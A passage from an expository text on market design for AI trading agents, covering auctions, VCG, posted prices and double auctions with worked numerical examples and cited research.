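No other bid earns more than an honest one in any column. In the haggle, a stubborn agent took 8 from a flexible one, while two flexible agents would have split evenly. In the auction, an honest agent earns as much against a rival that gives up as an agent that always bids 100. Against honest bidders, the agent that always bids 100 earns less than an honest one, because it sometimes pays 10 for an item worth 8. Selection in a mixed population therefore favors honest bidding.

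But if one agent always bids 100 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid alone. The first agent's user gets every item for free, even those the other user values more. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, worked out every equilibrium of the second-price auction with three or more bidders, and Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *All equilibria of the multi-unit Vickrey auction*, did the same for sales of several identical units. Besides honest bidding, they found less extreme versions of this arrangement. In a version with a threshold of 6, every agent whose user values the item above 6 bids honestly. Below 6, one favored agent bids 6 and the others bid 0. The favored agent can then get an item its user values at 3 for nothing, while a rival whose user values it at 5 bids 0 because it would have to pay 6 to win.

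Blume and Heidhues proved that a reserve price high enough to exclude some bidders eliminates these equilibria. With a reserve of 1, the favored agent drops out when its user's value is below 1, because winning would cost 1. Rivals whose users value the item at more than 1 then have a chance of winning, so they start to bid. Their bids make it risky for the favored agent to bid 6 for an item worth 2, so the arrangement breaks down and everyone with a value above the reserve ends up bidding honestly.

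That argument depends on values varying from one auction to the next. A random reserve price works more directly. If the operator draws the reserve evenly between 0 and 10 after the bids are in, an agent that bids 100 for an item worth 8 will sometimes pay more than 8, even against a rival that bids 0. These overpayments cost it an average of 0.20 per auction.

The rival still gains nothing by bidding honestly while the other agent bids 100. To change that, the operator can add randomness of the kind Aggarwal and colleagues proposed. In one auction in ten, for instance, it could pick one of the two agents at random and sell to it at the random price if its bid is at least that high. These sales would make an agent that bids 0 for an item worth 8 lose an average of 0.16 per auction compared with bidding honestly, whatever its rival does. Honesty would then be strictly better than any other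 bid. With honest bidders who value the item at 10 and 8, the random sales would waste only about 2 per cent of the gains.

### Bidding to hurt a rival

When agents are selected on relative profit, a losing agent has a reason to raise the price the winner pays. With values of 10 and 8, honest bids give the winner a profit of 2. If the losing agent bids 9.5 instead of 8, the winner's profit falls to 0.5 and the loser still pays nothing.

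Economists call this *spite*, though it may be a calculated business decision. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) gives the example of a closed market, where a competitor's loss today probably means more profit for the bidder later. The tactic is safest for an agent that knows it will lose. *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007) predicts that spiteful bidders who know each other's values will overbid when the rival's value is higher.

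Overbidding can raise an agent's profit relative to its rival's even when the agent doesn't know the rival's value. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) considers a bidder who cares as much about reducing its rival's profit as about increasing its own. If values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 and the rival bids honestly, the spiteful bidder's best bid is halfway between its value and 10, so an agent with a value of 8 bids 9. This strategy cuts its user's average profit from 1.67 to 1.25, because the agent sometimes wins at a price above its value, but it cuts the rival's from 1.67 to 0.42. Selection on relative profit would therefore favor the spiteful agent, even though selection on absolute profit would eliminate it.

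If both agents are equally spiteful, the model's equilibrium bid is 3.33 plus two thirds of the value. The agent with the higher value still wins, so no gains from trade are lost, but the average price rises from 3.33 to 5.56 and each user's average profit falls to 0.56. In a first-price auction, the same two agents would bid two thirds of their values. The average price would be 4.44, and each user would earn an average of 1.11, twice as much. A losing bid in a first-price auction doesn't change what the winner pays, so an agent can reduce its rival's profit only by outbidding it. Brandt and colleagues found more generally that second-price auctions bring in more revenue than first-price ones whenever bidders are at all spiteful but still care about their own profit. For users whose agents compete on relative performance, the strategy-proof format may be the worse choice.

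### Why VCG is rare

Under weak assumptions, VCG is the only direct mechanism that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, chooses the best possible allocation and charges losers nothing. A designer who dislikes its results has to give up one of these properties. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, knew of no commercial use of VCG beyond simple second-price auctions and sales of identical items. Facebook has since used VCG to sell advertising, but such uses remain unusual.

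For a seller, the most serious objection to VCG is low revenue. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells two radio licenses. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single license, while two others will each pay $2 billion for one. VCG correctly gives the two small bidders a license each, and charges them nothing. If either small bidder were absent, the remaining bidders could get at most $2 billion of value from the licenses. They already get that much when both small bidders take part, so neither small bidder causes the others any loss. If one of the small bidders had not bid, the government would have earned $2 billion.

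That result is also unstable. The losing bidder could offer the government $1 billion to cancel the auction and sell that bidder both licenses, and both sides would gain. This incentive to trade outside the market exists even when every agent bids honestly and none is stubborn. Ausubel and Milgrom showed that the problem can't arise if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another. If the first bidder had valued each license at $1 billion separately, the government would have earned $2 billion. But a single bidder that needs a complete package can be enough to cause the problem, and agents that buy flights with hotels, or computing power with data, often need one.

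Honest bids also reveal information that others can use in later negotiations. Rothkopf imagines a builder who can complete a project for $100 million and bids that amount in a second-price auction for the contract. The next-lowest bid is $150 million, so the builder wins the contract at that price. It then has to negotiate with banks, subcontractors and unions, who all know that it has $50 million to spare, and a stubborn subcontractor can use that figure to decide how much to demand. Bidders who foresee this will overstate their costs, even though the auction is strategy-proof on its own. Encryption could hide the bids, and Ausubel and Milgrom point out that many people already trust eBay with their maximum bids.

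Selling several items also requires many bids, because $n$ items can form $2^n - 1$ possible packages, which is 1,023 for 10 items and more than a million for 20. The operator then has to find the best allocation, and repeat the search with each winner removed to calculate the payments. No known method can do this quickly for every large sale. An approximate answer isn't good enough, because *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2007) proves that essentially all reasonable shortcuts for such auctions destroy the guarantee of honesty. Faster computers and agents that can fill in a million bids would help, but the agents would still have to find out what each package is worth to their users.

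Spending limits are another problem, which Walmart's planned caps would bring to any VCG market. In a single-item second-price auction, an agent bids its user's value or the cap, whichever is lower. That strategy can fail with two items. In a scaled-down version of an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a user values one item at 10 and two at 20 but can't bid more than 12. One rival bids 8 for a single item, and another bids either 0 or 11. The agent would never have to pay more than 8. If the second rival bids 0, the agent must bid less than 4 for a single item to win both. If that rival bids 11, the agent must bid more than 8 for a single item to win one. No bid is best in both cases, so the agent has to guess what its rivals will bid.

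Even second-price auctions stop being strategy-proof when they are held in a series. If a builder needs one ton of sand by Wednesday, and there are auctions on Monday and Tuesday, its best bid on Monday depends on how much competition it expects on Tuesday. Agents that can search many marketplaces at once will often face this situation.

### An auction for agent services

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, avoids the worst of these difficulties because each request needs only one agent. It uses VCG to assign clients' requests to AI agents that run on different language models. Since there are no packages to bid on, a standard algorithm can find the exact best assignment quickly.

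An operator, the *hub*, collects requests for a few milliseconds and predicts the quality, delay and cost of sending each one to each agent. It favors an agent that has already handled the same conversation, which can reuse stored computations instead of reprocessing the whole text. A winning client pays the agent's cost plus the loss its request causes other clients. If one agent with a cost of 2 has room for one request, and two clients value the service at 10 and 7, the first client wins. It pays the cost of 2 plus the 5 of net value that the other client loses, for a total of 7, as in a second-price auction.

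On a test with multi-turn conversations, the agents could reuse stored computations for 80 per cent of the text, compared with 53 per cent for the best competing system. Liu and colleagues report a 35 per cent cost saving on this test relative to a system called MFRouter, but the saving was 27 per cent relative to RouterDC, the cheapest competitor in their results. On a second test, with long texts, IEMAS cost slightly more than MFRouter. The headline claim that IEMAS is up to 2.9 times faster compares it with the slowest system on that second test, where random assignment took only 17 per cent longer than IEMAS. The tests don't separate the effect of the payments from that of the routing, so they provide little evidence on whether the auction itself saves money.

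In a further simulation of 100 rounds, honest bidders earned more than bidders that always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. This fits the theory, though none of the bidders could learn or react to the others.

The larger gap is on the sellers' side, because the proof of honesty covers only clients. Liu and colleagues assume that agents report their costs honestly because the hub can measure how much text they process. But the hub multiplies that amount by each agent's prices, and the proof doesn't show that those prices match the agent's true costs. In the example above, suppose the agent claims a cost of 6 instead of 2. The first client still wins and pays 7, so neither client notices a difference. The hub pays the agent 6 instead of 2 and keeps 1 instead of 5, so the agent gains 4 by lying.

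## Posted prices

When one buyer meets one seller, there are no rival bids to set the price, so it has to be set another way. Under VCG, the operator would have to pay a subsidy equal to the entire gain from each trade, as in the opening haggle. If the buyer values the item at 10 and the seller's cost is 4, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10, so the operator has to cover the difference of 6.

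### The smallest possible subsidy

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no cleverer rule can avoid the loss when both traders are risk-neutral, their private figures are independent, and each figure has positive probability density throughout its own interval, with the interiors of the two intervals overlapping. Their impossibility theorem holds even under weak requirements for honesty and voluntary participation. Honesty only has to be best on average when the other side is honest, and participation is voluntary if nobody who knows their own figure expects to lose by taking part.

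The trouble is that a rule has to pay for honesty. Suppose that value and cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that every worthwhile trade happens. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could pose as one with a value of 0.7. It would trade on that buyer's terms and get an item worth 0.1 more to it each time, so the rule has to leave it at least that much more profit. In general, a buyer's expected profit has to rise with its value $v$ at a rate equal to its chance of trading, which here is also $v$. The buyer therefore expects at least

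$$\int_0^v t\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2},$$

which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives sellers an average of at least 1/6. Together the two sides need 1/3, but the possible gains average only 1/6, so the operator has to add at least another 1/6. VCG's subsidy averages exactly that much. In this case, an operator saves nothing by settling for honesty that is best only on average.

When the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be only one of two numbers, a fixed price can avoid the theorem's limit, as the halfway rule did earlier. If the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces the only worthwhile trade without a subsidy. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that adding even a small probability density across the full range of costs and values makes full efficiency without a subsidy impossible again.

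### Why the price has to ignore both reports

*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy without a subsidy from the operator. The operator sets a price without regard to either side's report, and the trade happens if both sides accept it.

If the buyer's report is fixed and the seller could change the price by changing its own report, the seller would pick whichever report sold at the highest price, so the price can't depend on the seller's report. By the same logic, it can't depend on the buyer's. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) notes that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so both face a single price that depends on neither report.

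Hagerty and Rogerson's proof needed some technical conditions, which *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2015) removed for risk-neutral traders. The proof also covers rules that use randomness. In one of their examples, the operator collects both reports, sets the price halfway between them, and lets the trade happen with a probability equal to the gap. Although the price depends on the reports, this rule is strategy-proof because it is equivalent to a random posted price. An operator that drew a price evenly between 0 and 1 and offered it to both sides would produce the same chance of trade and the same average price. With a cost of 0.2 and a value of 0.8, an honest seller sells 60 per cent of the time at 0.5, for an average profit of 0.18. If it claims a cost of 0.4, the price rises to 0.6, but the chance of a sale falls to 40 per cent and the average profit to 0.16.

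Posted prices also work with agents that reason badly. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) assumes that traders think only a few steps ahead about each other instead of playing an equilibrium. If the designer can't tell how many steps, random posted prices are the only mechanisms that lead such traders to report their values truthfully. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) reports a similar result for several goods.

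The result assumes that the operator keeps nothing. An operator that may keep the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives can use other strategy-proof rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a broker who, in the uniform case, charges the buyer the seller's cost plus 1/2 and pays the seller the buyer's value minus 1/2. Neither side's report affects its own price, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. But trade happens only when value exceeds cost by at least 1/2, which loses half the possible gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

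### What a fixed price loses

The table compares four rules that need no subsidy, with value and cost again uniform between 0 and 1. Percentages are shares of the possible gains of 1/6.

| Rule | Total gains | Seller's part | Buyer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway rule with sealed figures | 9/64 (84%) | 9/128 (42%) | 9/128 (42%) |
| Neutral price of 1/2 | 1/8 (75%) | 1/16 (37.5%) | 1/16 (37.5%) |
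| Seller names a final price | 1/8 (75%) | 1/12 (50%) | 1/24 (25%) |
| Random price between 0 and 1 | 1/12 (50%) | 1/24 (25%) | 1/24 (25%) |

At a price of 1/2, a trade happens only if the buyer's value is above 1/2 and the seller's cost is below it. That is true in one meeting in four, and the average gain from those trades is 1/2, so the average gain per meeting is 1/8. A fixed price can allow a trade with a small gain and block one with a larger gain. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.51 can trade with a seller whose cost is 0.49, for a gain of 0.02, but a buyer with a value of 0.45 can't trade with a seller whose cost is 0.05, which would have gained 0.40.

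The halfway rule, from Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, does better in theory. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary rule without a subsidy can beat its best-known equilibrium in the uniform case. But *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) found uncountably many other equilibria, some of which capture none of the gains from trade. People seem to avoid these bad equilibria. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the gains and bid roughly as the best-known equilibrium predicts.

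Selection among agents is a bigger threat to the 84 per cent. In the model of toughness described earlier, the halfway rule ends up losing 35 per cent of the possible gains, whereas a fixed price loses 25 per cent and doesn't reward toughness. The fixed price, though cruder, may therefore be more efficient when agents are under selection.

### When one side names the price

A seller with a cost of $c$ that names a final price $p$ earns $(p-c)(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p = (1+c)/2$. A seller with a cost of 0 names 0.50, and one with a cost of 0.40 names 0.70. The total gains are the same as with the neutral price of 1/2, but the seller keeps two thirds of them.

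Both rules give the buyer a price that it can only accept or decline, so they may look identical to the buyer. But when the seller chooses the price, the marketplace is enforcing a hard-line demand. To get 8 in the opening haggle, the seller's agent needed a floor that it could not lower. A rule that lets the agent name the price and forbids counteroffers makes that commitment for it. If the agent also knows that the buyer values the item at 10, it can name 9.99.

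Unlike a neutral price, a seller's price also responds to stubborn buyers. If the seller's agent can see that the buyer's agent can't pay more than 3, its best choice is to set the price at 3.

Pricing software can weaken the competition that normally limits what sellers charge. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models competing firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. The competitive price is the dominant choice in any single round, and prices eventually reach it at every learning speed. Firms may still prefer slow algorithms, because slowness commits them to keeping prices high for longer before they fall to the competitive level.

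### Pricing agents and buying agents

A seller's agent with data on each customer can set a different price for each. In a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, personalized prices raised expected profit by an estimated 19 per cent over the best uniform price. They also cut consumers' total surplus by 23 per cent, although more than 60 per cent of consumers would have paid less. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) cites this result and asks what happens when the customer also has an agent.

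In Xie's model, the seller's agent estimates what the item is worth to the buyer and names a price. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and accepts only if the price leaves its user a required share of the value. Both users set these rules in advance and can't override them during the deal. Suppose the seller's rule promises to leave the buyer a share $\eta$ of the estimated value $m_S$, while the buyer's rule demands a share $\sigma$ of its own estimate $m_B$. A trade requires

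$$(1-\eta)\,m_S \le (1-\sigma)\,m_B.$$

If both shares are 20 per cent and the seller's agent estimates the value at 12, it asks for 9.60. A buyer's agent that estimates the value at 10 won't pay more than 8, so the deal fails even though both agents apply the same fairness rule. With these shares, the deal fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

A strict buying rule can still benefit the buyer. When the buyer can verify the seller's estimate, the seller's most profitable price always equals one of the possible price limits of the buyer's agent. Raising the required share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers those limits by 21 per cent, and an unrestricted seller's price falls with them. The seller charges less because the agent would refuse a deal that its user would gladly accept.

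Xie argues that secrecy makes users choose such rigid rules, and that proof of how a seller's agent set its price could make both sides less demanding. In one numerical example, the share the buyer requires falls from 25 to 5 per cent once the seller can prove that its agent followed a restrained pricing rule. The seller adopts that rule, and its payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof.

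The example is sensitive to its assumptions, however. Xie sets the buyer's cost of using the strict rule, which includes good deals wrongly rejected, at 0.223. Given the other figures, both sides soften only if this cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Xie also assumes, rather than derives, that proof makes restraint five times as valuable to the seller's future business. Even then, the proof shows only that the agent followed its rule, and the agent's estimate of the value could still be wrong.

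### Setting a neutral price

A neutral operator needs some general knowledge of users' values and costs, though sometimes very little. It doesn't need to know anything about the two users who are trading. Suppose that values and costs follow the same distribution, as they might in a second-hand market where anyone can buy or sell. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (Kang, Pernice and Vondrák, 2021) proves that the best fixed price is then the average of that distribution, and that this price always captures at least half of the possible gains. An operator that knows only one true figure from a past trader, picked at random, can use that figure as the price and still capture half of the gains on average. The random price in the table above is an example.

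*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when values and costs follow different distributions, a fixed price loses at most half the gains from trade if the median cost is below the median value. Any price between the two medians achieves this, because at least half the sellers and half the buyers will accept it. If the median cost is above the median value, a single price can do much worse.

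Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and the buyer's value is 10 with 90% probability and 90 otherwise. The possible gains from trade average 12.50. A price of 10 captures 9 of this on average, because sellers with a cost of 20 won't trade. Raising the price to 20 brings those sellers in but loses the buyers with a value of 10, and captures only 8. In similar examples with more levels of cost and value, where higher-value buyers are increasingly rare, the best price's share of the gains can fall towards zero.

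*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) establishes the exact worst case for a fixed price, with computer-checked proofs. Welfare here means the item's value to whoever ends up with it, so it includes the value the seller started with. The best fixed price always secures at least 73.8 per cent of the highest possible welfare, and no strategy-proof rule that balances its budget exactly can guarantee more. Giving a dominant strategy to only one of the two sides raises the guarantee slightly, to at least 74.6 per cent.

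The guarantee for gains from trade is much weaker. When the possible gains are as large as the seller's average cost, the best price is guaranteed to capture at least 54 per cent of them. That falls to 36 per cent when the gains are a tenth as large as the cost, and to 26 per cent when they are a hundredth as large. These are worst cases. In the uniform example, where the gains are a third as large as the average cost, a price of 1/2 captures 75 per cent. But in a market with thin margins and very uneven users, a fixed price is likely to block many good deals.

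Letting one side name the price avoids part of this loss, because that side can base the price on its own cost or value. In the example with costs of 0 and 20, a seller with a cost of 0 would name 10, one with a cost of 20 would name 90, and every worthwhile trade would happen. Fei (2022), in *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*, proved that an operator who picks one side at random to name the price secures at least 1/3.15 of the possible gains, about 32 per cent, whatever the distributions of costs and values. No neutral price can guarantee any fixed share. The drawback of letting one side name the price is that prices again respond to a visible commitment from the other side.

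### Learning the price from past trades

An operator without data has to experiment with prices. *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback* (Jin, 2026) compares what operators can learn from different kinds of information, measured by *regret*, the gains lost over $T$ trades compared with the best fixed price. If the operator sees everyone's true values and costs after each trade, and their distribution doesn't change, regret grows only with about $\sqrt{T}$. Usually the operator sees only who accepted, which doesn't reveal how much a trade was worth. If it must also avoid a loss on every trade, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so in the worst case it never learns a good price.

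An operator that only has to balance its books over the whole period can do better, because it can save money first and then spend it on experiments. Its regret is about $T^{2/3}$ when value and cost are independent and $T^{3/4}$ when they are not. Ignoring constants, the average regret over a million trades is about 1 per cent of the largest possible gain per trade in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. Jin's own method, for operators that know one side's figure, starts by charging buyers more than it pays sellers. Later it occasionally offers the seller the highest possible price and the buyer a random one, at a loss, to find out what buyers will pay.

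The platform can also use the same data to increase its own profit. According to *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026), a platform can learn its most profitable pair of prices just from whether each trade happened. Its regret grows roughly as $T^{3/5}$ or $\sqrt{T}$, depending on which standard assumptions the values satisfy. The platform sees its profit on every trade but never its users' gains. In the uniform case, its most profitable prices are 2/3 for the buyer and 1/3 for the seller. Trades at these prices capture 44 per cent of the possible gains, and the platform keeps half of that.

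Jin's setting assumes a new buyer and a new seller each time. An agent that returns can gain by being stubborn if the operator uses its refusals to set later prices. Suppose a buyer's agent with a value of 10 declines a price of 5, and the operator responds by lowering the price to 3. The agent gives up a gain of 5 once but gains an extra 2 on every later trade, so three later trades more than make up for the loss. An operator can remove this incentive by setting each user's price from other users' data alone, as long as the users' agents don't act together.

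### Fixed prices in the field

Most evidence from real markets concerns prices that sellers chose. On eBay, the share of sales by value at posted prices rose from 21 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2009. In *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets*, Einav, Farronato and colleagues (2018) compared listings in which the same seller offered the same item in both formats. In 2009, auctions were 11.5 percentage points more likely than posted-price listings to end in a sale, but their sale prices were about 16.5 per cent lower. In 2003, they had been only 4.7 per cent lower.

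Changes in the mix of sellers and products explain less than a sixth of the shift from auctions to posted prices. Einav and colleagues attribute it mainly to buyers' falling interest in auctions, which take time and attention, and to a lesser extent to more competition among retailers. Agents that bid for their users would remove much of the inconvenience, so auctions could become somewhat more common again. Auctions have lasted longest for items whose right price is hard to know. In 2009, sellers auctioned 79 per cent of listings labeled "used" but only 44 per cent of those labeled "new". The same uncertainty would make it hard for a neutral operator to price used and one-off items.

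Car sales allow a closer comparison of posted prices with haggling. *When to haggle, when to hold firm?* (Huang, 2020) reports that many large dealerships, including the largest new- and used-car chains, have adopted no-haggle prices over two decades. Buyers seem to value the change. A 2025 study cited in Jalopnik's *Is A 'No-Haggle' Car Dealership Really No-Haggle?* found that consumers were willing to pay over $1,100 more on a $20,000 car to avoid negotiating.

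Sellers can collect that premium. Toyota Canada's Access program required every dealer in a participating region to charge the same price for a given model. *The competitive implications of a “no-haggle” pricing strategy when others negotiate* (Zeng, Dasgupta and Weinberg, 2016) found that prices of family cars rose both at Toyota and at its closest competitor, which still haggled, while sales held steady. For entry-level models, prices stayed the same and sales increased. The program ended haggling, but it also stopped Toyota dealers from undercutting one another. The company dropped it after lawsuits.

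General Motors' Saturn brand sold cars at fixed prices from 1990 to 2009 but had trouble keeping dealers to them. According to Fortune's *Car buyers are still waiting for the no haggle revolution* (2014), the system worked at first because demand was strong and each dealer had an exclusive territory. When demand cooled, dealers officially kept the fixed price but hid discounts in generous trade-in offers.

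## Markets with many buyers and sellers, and swaps without money

A market with many buyers and sellers can use a *double auction*, in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a rule matches them and sets the prices. The market doesn't need a posted price, because the bids and asks of those who miss out can set the price for those who trade.

### How one bid moves the price

Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 5, and four sellers can each supply one at costs of 2, 4, 5 and 9. If the highest-value buyer is matched with the lowest-cost seller, and so on down the list, the first three pairs gain 8, 4 and 1. The fourth pair would lose 4, so the best result is three trades with total gains of 13.

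An ordinary double auction sets a single price at which equal numbers of buyers and sellers want to trade. If everyone is honest, any price between 5 and 6 works, and the operator might choose the midpoint, 5.50. The buyer with a value of 6 then earns 0.50. If it bid 5.10 instead, the range would shrink to 5 to 5.10, the price would fall to 5.05, and the buyer would earn 0.95. The seller with a cost of 5 could gain just as much by asking 5.90. If both do this, the bid is below the ask, and they lose a trade that would have earned them a combined 1.

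The operator can remove this temptation for sellers by always setting the price at the top of the range. The price is then either the lowest successful bid or the lowest unsuccessful ask, so a seller that trades can't affect it, and honesty is a dominant strategy for sellers. But buyers have more reason to bid low, because a cut in the lowest successful bid now lowers the price by the full amount instead of half.

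### McAfee's rule

McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, found a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides without a subsidy. It sometimes cancels the least valuable trade and uses that pair's figures as prices for everyone else:

1. Rank the bids $b_1, b_2, \dots$ from highest to lowest and the asks $s_1, s_2, \dots$ from lowest to highest. Let $k$ be the last rank at which the bid is at least as high as the ask.
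2. Calculate a trial price from the next pair, $p = (b_{k+1} + s_{k+1})/2$.
3. If $p$ lies between $s_k$ and $b_k$, the first $k$ pairs trade at $p$.
4. Otherwise, only the first $k-1$ pairs trade. The buyers pay $b_k$ and the sellers receive $s_k$.

In the example, $k$ is 3 and the trial price is $(5+9)/2 = 7$. That is outside the range from 5 to 6, so only two trades go through. The two buyers pay 6 each, the two sellers receive 5 each, and the operator keeps 2. These two trades produce 12 of the 13 units of possible gains. If the fourth seller's cost had been 6 instead of 9, the trial price would have been 5.50. All three pairs would have traded at that price, and the operator would have kept nothing.

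No trader sets its own price under this rule. The buyer with a value of 6 could get back into the market by bidding 9, but the trial price of 7 would then be acceptable, and it would pay 7 for something it values at 6. The seller with a cost of 5 could get in by asking 3, but it would receive only 4.

Stubbornness isn't profitable either. Suppose the seller with a cost of 2 refuses to take less than 8. The two sellers with costs of 4 and 5 now trade with the top two buyers at a price of 7, so the stubborn seller earns 0 instead of 3, while its rivals earn 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 0. The buyers here can trade with someone else, whereas in the haggle the other side had to give in or lose the deal.

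The operator's share can be large. If the bids are 10, 9 and 1 and the asks are 0, 1 and 19, the trial price is 10 and only one pair trades. The buyer pays 9 and the seller receives 1, so the operator keeps 8 of the 10 units of gain. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, devised a variant in which buyers pay exactly what sellers receive. In the first example, such a rule could set a single price of 6, exclude the buyer who bid 6, and draw lots to exclude one of the three sellers willing to sell at that price. The gains would average about 10.7, which is less than the 12 under McAfee's rule but more than the 10 that traders keep after the operator takes its 2.

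McAfee's rule also works only for traders who each want to buy or sell a single unit. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2017) extended the approach to traders with several units, as long as each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before.

### Large markets and thin ones

A trader in an ordinary double auction gains by shading its bid only if that bid happens to set the price. It loses a good trade if another trader's bid or offer falls between its bid and its true value. In a crowded market, a trader's bid rarely sets the price, and even a small misreport risks losing a good trade. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, proved that with $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers, equilibrium misreports shrink at least as fast as $1/m$. The share of possible gains from trade lost to misreporting shrinks at least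 as fast as $1/m^2$, so a market with ten times as many traders loses roughly a hundredth as large a share.

Strategy-proof alternatives improve more slowly as the market grows. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* puts the loss at $1/m$ for a rule with separate prices for buyers and sellers, like McAfee's, and at $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a fixed price. A fixed price loses trades when, by chance, more traders accept it on one side than on the other. Suppose there are 100 traders on each side, with values and costs uniform between 0 and 1. About 50 buyers and 50 sellers will accept a price of 1/2, but the two numbers typically differ by 5 or 6, so some willing traders find no partner. The market loses about 5 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 25 per cent for a single pair.

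A rough calculation for the same market suggests that canceled trades under McAfee's rule lose only about 0.02 per cent of the possible gains, while the operator keeps about 1 per cent. The $1/m$ figure therefore seems to include the operator's share as a loss. If the operator returns that money in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's bids, a large market loses very little by making honest bidding every trader's best strategy.

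*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a design standard based on the effect of market size. A rule meets it if honest reporting is best for an agent that treats the market's prices as beyond its control. This is weaker than strategy-proofness because honesty only has to come close to the best possible payoff once the market is large enough, and only on average over the others' possible reports, not against every combination of them.

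A double auction with one price for everyone can meet this standard, but a market that pairs buyers with sellers and splits the difference within each pair doesn't, because each agent's own bid still counts for half of its price however many other pairs there are. So bringing thousands of haggling agents onto one platform doesn't make them honest unless the platform also pools their bids.

Pooling requires goods that buyers regard as interchangeable, such as an hour on a standard processor. It does little for a particular used car or a custom repair. In a thin market, the least valuable trade may be the only one. Suppose two buyers value a rare camera at 10 and 7, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 15. Only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 4 should trade, for a gain of 6. McAfee's trial price is 11, which is too high for that buyer, so the rule cancels the trade and the whole gain is lost.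 With a single buyer and a single seller, there is no other pair to supply a trial price, so the operator has to use a posted price, with the losses described earlier.

### Which trading strategies take over

Most real exchanges use rules that are not strategy-proof. In *An evolutionary game-theoretic comparison of two double-auction market designs*, Phelps, Parsons and McBurney studied which strategies spread under two such rules. A *clearing house* waits until every trader has submitted a bid or an ask, then matches them all at once. A *continuous* double auction executes a trade as soon as a bid meets an ask.

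Honest bidding can reduce the total gain from trade in a continuous auction. With the values and costs from the first example, the buyer at 5 might arrive first and trade with the seller at 2, followed by 6 with 4, 8 with 5 and 10 with 9. All four pairs trade, but the total gain is 9 instead of 13. Traders who hold out for better prices can prevent some of these poor matches.

The simulated markets had 6 or 10 traders, half of them buyers. Each trader used one of three strategies: reporting its true figure, learning by trial and error in a way modeled on human behavior, or using a program that adjusted its profit margin to market conditions. Phelps and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of each possible combination of strategies, 28 for 6 traders and 66 for 10, and recorded the average payoffs. They then applied the replicator dynamics to these payoffs, starting from 1,000 random mixes of strategies.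 The percentages below are how often each strategy took over, and the figures in brackets are the share of the possible gains realized when everyone uses it.

| Strategy | Clearing house, 6 traders | Clearing house, 10 traders | Continuous, 6 traders | Continuous, 10 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling | 24% (1.00) | 38% (1.00) | 14% (0.87) | 5% (0.86) |
| Human-like learning | 35% (1.00) | 11% (0.99) | 54% (0.97) | 70% (0.97) |
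| Automated program | 41% (0.94) | 51% (0.99) | 33% (0.92) | 25% (0.94) |

As the market grew, truth-telling became more successful in the clearing house, which fits the theory, but less successful in the continuous auction. Each strategy was stable once nearly everyone used it, so the outcome depended on the starting mix of strategies. Traders may therefore keep their old habits after an operator switches from a continuous auction to a clearing house. Weighting the outcomes by how often they occurred, Phelps and colleagues estimated that 10 traders would realize 99 per cent of the possible gains in the clearing house and 96 per cent in the continuous auction.

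Three strategies is a small set, and the success of honesty depends on which others are available. When traders can also choose a strategy that estimates each bid's chance of success from past trades, and one that waits until the market is about to close, truth-telling no longer takes over, even in a clearing house. The clearing house still realizes nearly all the possible gains, so this dishonesty does little harm to the traders as a group.

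Letting the market's rules evolve together with the traders is harder. In *Auctions, evolution, and multi-agent learning*, Phelps, Cai and colleagues describe an experiment in which efficiency reached about 95 per cent when both evolved and about 75 per cent when only the traders did. But the traders learned little more than a constant markup, and a typical evolved pricing rule just subtracted a constant from the bid. The researchers suspected that more sophisticated traders could exploit such a rule.

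### Swapping in rings

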